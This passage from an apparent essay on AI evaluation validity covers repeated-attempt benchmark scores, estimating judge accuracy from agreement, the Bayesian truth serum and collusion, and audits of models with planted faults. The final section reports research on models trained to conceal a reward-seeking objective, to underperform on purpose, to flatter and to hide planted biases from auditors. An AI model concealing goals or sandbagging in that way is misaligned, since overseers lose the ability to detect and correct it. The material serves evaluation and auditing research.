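C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. This comes to 1 if all six attempts were right, 1/3 if five were, 1/15 if four were, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the score for the family. A model that slipped once in 24 attempts would be right 96% of the time but would score only 33% on that family.

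| Model | Right on one attempt | Right on all 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top five models got 96% to 98% on a single attempt but averaged 85.8% when all 16 had to be right. Much of that drop comes from how strict the measure is. Human volunteers averaged 91% on the questions they tried, even after the researchers removed the ones people found hardest. A person who was right 91% of the time and made mistakes at random would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time.

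The leading models are also more consistent on individual questions than the strict score suggests. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.9% chance of getting at least one of four attempts right and a 97.5% chance of getting all four right, so its result on a question hardly ever changed. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 83.6% and 52.6%. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict score came from consistent failures, where a model missed a question on all six attempts.

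Ranking the models by the strict score instead of the ordinary one swaps only two pairs of neighbouring models. The strict score therefore helps little in choosing between models, but it is useful for deciding whether to let one work unchecked. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single attempt and by 29.4 when every attempt counts.

Models are probably more dependable on ordinary easy tasks than these scores suggest, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on a trial panel got it wrong. Marking errors also matter more than usual. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the answers, and when Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the failures, it flagged some as possibly correct, amounting to about 0.3% of all attempts. If errors occurred at random at that rate, they would lower a perfect model's strict score by almost 5 points.

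*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tested whether the same questions are hard for a model each time. It took 50 answers from the small model Qwen3-8B to every question on six benchmarks and split them at random into two halves. Across questions, the shares of correct answers in the two halves correlated at 0.85 or higher. That is good repeatability, but each half contained 25 attempts per question, and a single attempt would be much noisier.

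Experts can do badly on tests of consistency. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study of computing education in which 28 graders using the same marking criteria barely agreed, and individual graders were inconsistent when they marked the same work again. In a British medical exam, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. A researcher could test an endorser's consistency by asking them to judge the same transcripts again a month later, with the model's name removed.

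A model can also give highly repeatable answers and still contradict itself. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), an AI model called Scout gave the same answer to a repeated question about 93% of the time. But when given opposing statements about personality, it contradicted itself about 21% of the time, as a person would by claiming to be both shy and outgoing.

### What the questions cover

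Cronbach and Meehl advise defining the full range of tasks in a subject and then sampling from it systematically. Even a careful plan can leave gaps. Kelly and colleagues planned 23 categories of question, but no questions about analogies, probability or dates survived their quality checks. More than half of the surviving questions include a picture, so someone who wants a model to read contracts would learn more from the text-only scores. On the strict measure, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on text-only questions and 64% to 89% on questions with pictures.

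To check whether a benchmark covers what it is meant to measure, two teams could independently write questions from the same definition. If the two sets ranked models very differently, at least one set would be a poor sample, or the definition would be too vague to test. Existing benchmarks also tend not to resemble real work, and Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of those they reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

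Watching how a test-taker reaches an answer can also show what a question measures. If students often fail a mathematics question because they misread it, as in one of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, a low score may mean poor reading. Kelly and colleagues used an AI judge to look for the causes of wrong answers, and it attributed 73% of them to misreading a picture. A low score on this benchmark is therefore better evidence of poor vision than of poor reasoning. The judge also found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while following a simple text procedure. In 42 of these, the model had worked out the right result but then wrote down a different one.

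### Agreement and separation

Convergent validity is agreement between different tests of the same quality. A test has discriminant validity if its scores don't vary with qualities its makers wanted to exclude.

Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two tests unexpectedly disagree, either test may be flawed, or the two may not measure the same quality. Arena's and Gray Swan's conflicting results for Grok 4.7 leave all three explanations open. A measurement using a different method could help show which explanation is right.

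Correlations can put rough limits on how valid a test is. Suppose psychologists define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a supposed test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two tests have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the scores also correlate at 0.60 with a better but imperfect measure of creativity, then creativity probably accounts for at least 36% of the variation, and at most 84%.

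The maker of an AI honesty test could publish the same two limits. The test's correlation with general ability would give the upper limit, and its correlation with a very different honesty test would suggest the lower one. For ETHICS, general ability leaves a third of the variation in scores unexplained, so the upper limit would be one third.

### Outcomes and coaching

Comparing scores with results in use is the most convincing test for a buyer, as the trials in medicine and software showed. But the outcome used for comparison may itself be a poor measure, especially if it is an expert's opinion. Cronbach and Meehl compare this with the history of temperature. People first judged heat by touch, and thermometers roughly agreed with them. Because thermometers also gave different observers the same reading, and showed that samples of one substance melted at almost the same temperature, people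 eventually trusted them over touch.

Researchers first checked early intelligence tests against teachers' opinions. An AI test could likewise start by matching experts' verdicts and later be used to correct them, but only after its results fit other observations better than the experts' verdicts did.

Resistance to optimisation raises a similar question to coaching pupils for a test. If coaching also improves their schoolwork, the test still measures something useful, but if it improves only their results, the test is a poor measure of ability. To check a leaderboard such as Arena, researchers could repeat Singh and colleagues' training trial and add the comparison it lacked, a copy of the model trained on the same amount of other conversation. They could then try every copy on several tests that measure the same quality.

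Test makers can make coaching harder without measuring its effect. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private. OpenAI checked whether models could reproduce details of SWE-bench Verified tasks before solving them, and it recommends this kind of check.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Independence is hard to test because judges can agree through skill or through shared mistakes. If their mistakes are unrelated, we can estimate each judge's accuracy from the pattern of agreement. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes a way to do this for medical records, where observers may disagree about a patient and nobody knows the true answer.

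A simple case shows how this is possible. Judges A, B and C each say whether many AI systems are safe. Each judge is equally likely to be wrong about a safe system and an unsafe one, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a judge is right with probability *a*, let *e* = 2*a* − 1, which is 0 for tossing a coin and 1 for perfect accuracy. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) = (1 + e₁e₂) / 2

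Doubling the agreement and subtracting 1 therefore gives the product of the two judges' *e* values.

| Pair | How often they agree | Product of their *e* values |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.48 |
| A and C | 66% | 0.32 |
| B and C | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the two products that include A, and dividing by the one that doesn't, cancels B and C and leaves the square of A's value:

e for A = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8

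A is therefore right 90% of the time. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C, so B is right 80% of the time and C 70%. The calculation doesn't require knowing the correct verdict on any system.

Dawid and Skene's full method also works with more than two possible verdicts and with judges who are better at spotting some answers than others. It starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority verdict, and uses it to estimate each judge's error rates. It then improves the guess by giving better judges more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

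The method needs many cases. With only 100, chance could easily shift the 62% agreement between B and C to 52% or 72%, which would make the estimate for A useless. With 1,000, the margin of error is about 3 points either way, so A's estimated accuracy would range from about 86% to 96% even if the other two agreement rates were exact.

It also fails if judges copy each other. For example, A and B might start comparing notes and come to agree 80% of the time, while each is still right as often as before.

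| Judge | True accuracy | Estimate after A and B compare notes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95% |
| B | 80% | 84% |
| C | 70% | 68% |

A and B both look better than they are, and C looks worse because it stayed independent. The effect on a joint verdict is larger. If safe and unsafe systems are equally common and A and B both say "safe", the odds that they are right are 36 to 1 when they work separately and 15 to 1 after they compare notes. Anyone who trusted the new estimates and still assumed A and B were independent would put the odds at about 91 to 1.

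Heavy copying can be detected from the agreement rates. If A and B agreed 90% of the time, the formula would put A's accuracy at 102%, which is impossible. A fourth judge allows a finer check, because four accuracies would then have to fit six pairwise agreement rates, and the rate for A and B would be too high to be consistent with the others.

But the method can't detect a mistake that every judge shares. It also can't tell these three judges from three who are wrong 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, because the judges in each group would agree with each other equally often. So anyone using the method has to assume that the judges are better than chance.

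This method doesn't suit Arena's votes, because normally only one visitor judges each pair of answers. Artificial Analysis could try it on its panels of three AI judges, but with only three judges there would be no agreement data left over to detect modest copying.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Judges may also hide what they think. In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a way to reward honest answers that nobody can check. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

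score = log(actual share / average predicted share)

A separate payment rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose an AI system is equally likely to be faulty or sound. If it is faulty, 70% of reviewers notice a fault, and if it is sound, 20% think they see one. A reviewer who sees a fault should predict that 59% of reviewers will report one, while a reviewer who sees nothing should predict 34%. The table shows the scores for a large group that answers honestly, with predictions averaged by geometric mean.

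| | Faulty system | Sound system |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who report a fault | 70% | 20% |
| Average prediction of that share | 50% | 38% |
| Score for reporting a fault | 0.34 | −0.63 |
| Score for reporting no fault | −0.46 | 0.28 |

If a reviewer sees a fault, there is a 78% chance that the system is faulty. Reporting the fault therefore earns the reviewer 0.12 on average, while hiding it earns −0.29. A reviewer who sees no fault earns 0.08 on average for saying so and −0.37 for reporting one. Honest reporting earns more in both cases, even though nobody ever finds out whether the system was faulty.

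This works only under strong assumptions. The group must be large, so five outside testers would not be enough. Its members must start with the same beliefs about how common faults are and how often reviewers notice them, and each must expect the others to be honest. Researchers have since proposed many alternatives, some of which relax these conditions. Lehmann (2024) reviews them and suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

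The truth serum rewards sincerity rather than skill, so an honest reviewer who missed a fault can still earn money. But there is some evidence that it makes people more truthful. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports studies in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, when a third of the items were invented. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to know the invented items, and people answered more truthfully when they were paid by their scores.

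Collusion is a serious weakness of this scoring method. If all the reviewers agree to call a system safe and to predict that everyone else will too, the actual and predicted shares are both 100% and everyone scores 0. They lose nothing by colluding, and a developer's promise of future work could easily persuade them to do it.

People can also coordinate without any agreement. *Trick or Treat*, a 2014 paper by Gao, Mao and colleagues, showed this with peer prediction, a related method that pays people according to how their reports compare with other people's. Small groups of online workers played a game for 20 or 30 rounds. In each round, every player secretly received one of two kinds of sweet from the same house, then claimed to have one kind or the other. In one version, honest players could expect $0.91 each, but each would get $1.50 if they all claimed to have M&M's.

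The players couldn't talk but could see a summary of earlier claims. The share of games in which everyone used the M&M's strategy rose from 8% to about 46%, and only about 5% of games settled on honesty. In another version, the researchers cut the reward for everyone making the same claim to $0.15, well below the $0.50 that honest players could expect. Almost no games then settled on identical claims, and none settled on honesty.

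Two thirds of players who received a flat $0.90 a round, whatever they claimed, were honest throughout. These players also played alone and saw nobody else's claims, so pay wasn't the only difference. The truth serum uses a different scoring rule and might have done better. Still, both scoring methods compare reports only with other reports, so people can always coordinate on answers that ignore what they know, as Gao and colleagues explain. For reviewers with no strong reason to lie, a flat fee may be safer.

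*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train AI models when no stronger judge is available. The shared mistakes of models trained on similar data could have much the same effect as collusion. No major leaderboard seems to pay or score its judges by either method.

### Audits with planted faults

Researchers can plant a known fault in a model and see whether auditors find it. This resembles another of Cronbach and Meehl's checks, comparing groups that ought to differ. For example, a questionnaire about attitudes to the church should give different results for churchgoers and other people. In AI, the groups can be sound models and models trained to misbehave.

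In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high rewards through shortcuts and to conceal this objective, then asked four teams to audit it. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This shows that such audits can work, but four teams are too few to measure how often, since three successes in four are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. In a different exercise, auditors who could only exchange messages with models failed to identify the ones that were underperforming on purpose.

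People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in models, such as flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess it, which produced 56 models. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

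The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best extra tool, which had another AI model write varied texts for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the agent's success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest.

One model praised everything Anthropic's researchers showed it and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this bias by asking the model questions. A different tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the model had learned it.

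These rates can show how much a clean report should reassure us. Suppose half of all models have a serious hidden fault, and an auditor finds 35.5% of such faults and never raises a false alarm. A clean report would lower the chance of a fault from 50% to only 39%. If the auditor found 58% of faults, the chance would fall to 30%. A real auditor would also raise some false alarms, which AuditBench doesn't measure because every model in it has a planted behaviour. A real auditor also couldn't make ten guesses and have someone who knows the answer pick out the right one.

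Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually plant a fault by briefly training the model on a single behaviour, which changes a small part of the model that auditors can sometimes read directly. A fault that develops during ordinary training may be spread more widely. Auditors looking for a planted fault also know there is one to find. On the other hand, AuditBench's models were trained to hide their faults, and many models with natural faults would not be.

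Researchers can test auditors on "model organisms", which are models with a planted fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites evidence that results from such models depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained them. The paper proposes checking how natural a model's internal activity and written reasoning look before using it to test auditors.

Researchers can also let a fault develop indirectly. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) plants faults because the ground truth about natural ones is often unknown. One of its models was trained only on conversations in which the user was right and the model confirmed it. The researchers then tested whether the model would also confirm wrong answers. It had not been trained to do that, so the fault is closer to one that a developer might create by accident.

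A government could test third-party evaluators by sending them unlabelled models, some with planted faults and some without. It could then publish how many faults each evaluator found and how often it raised a false alarm.
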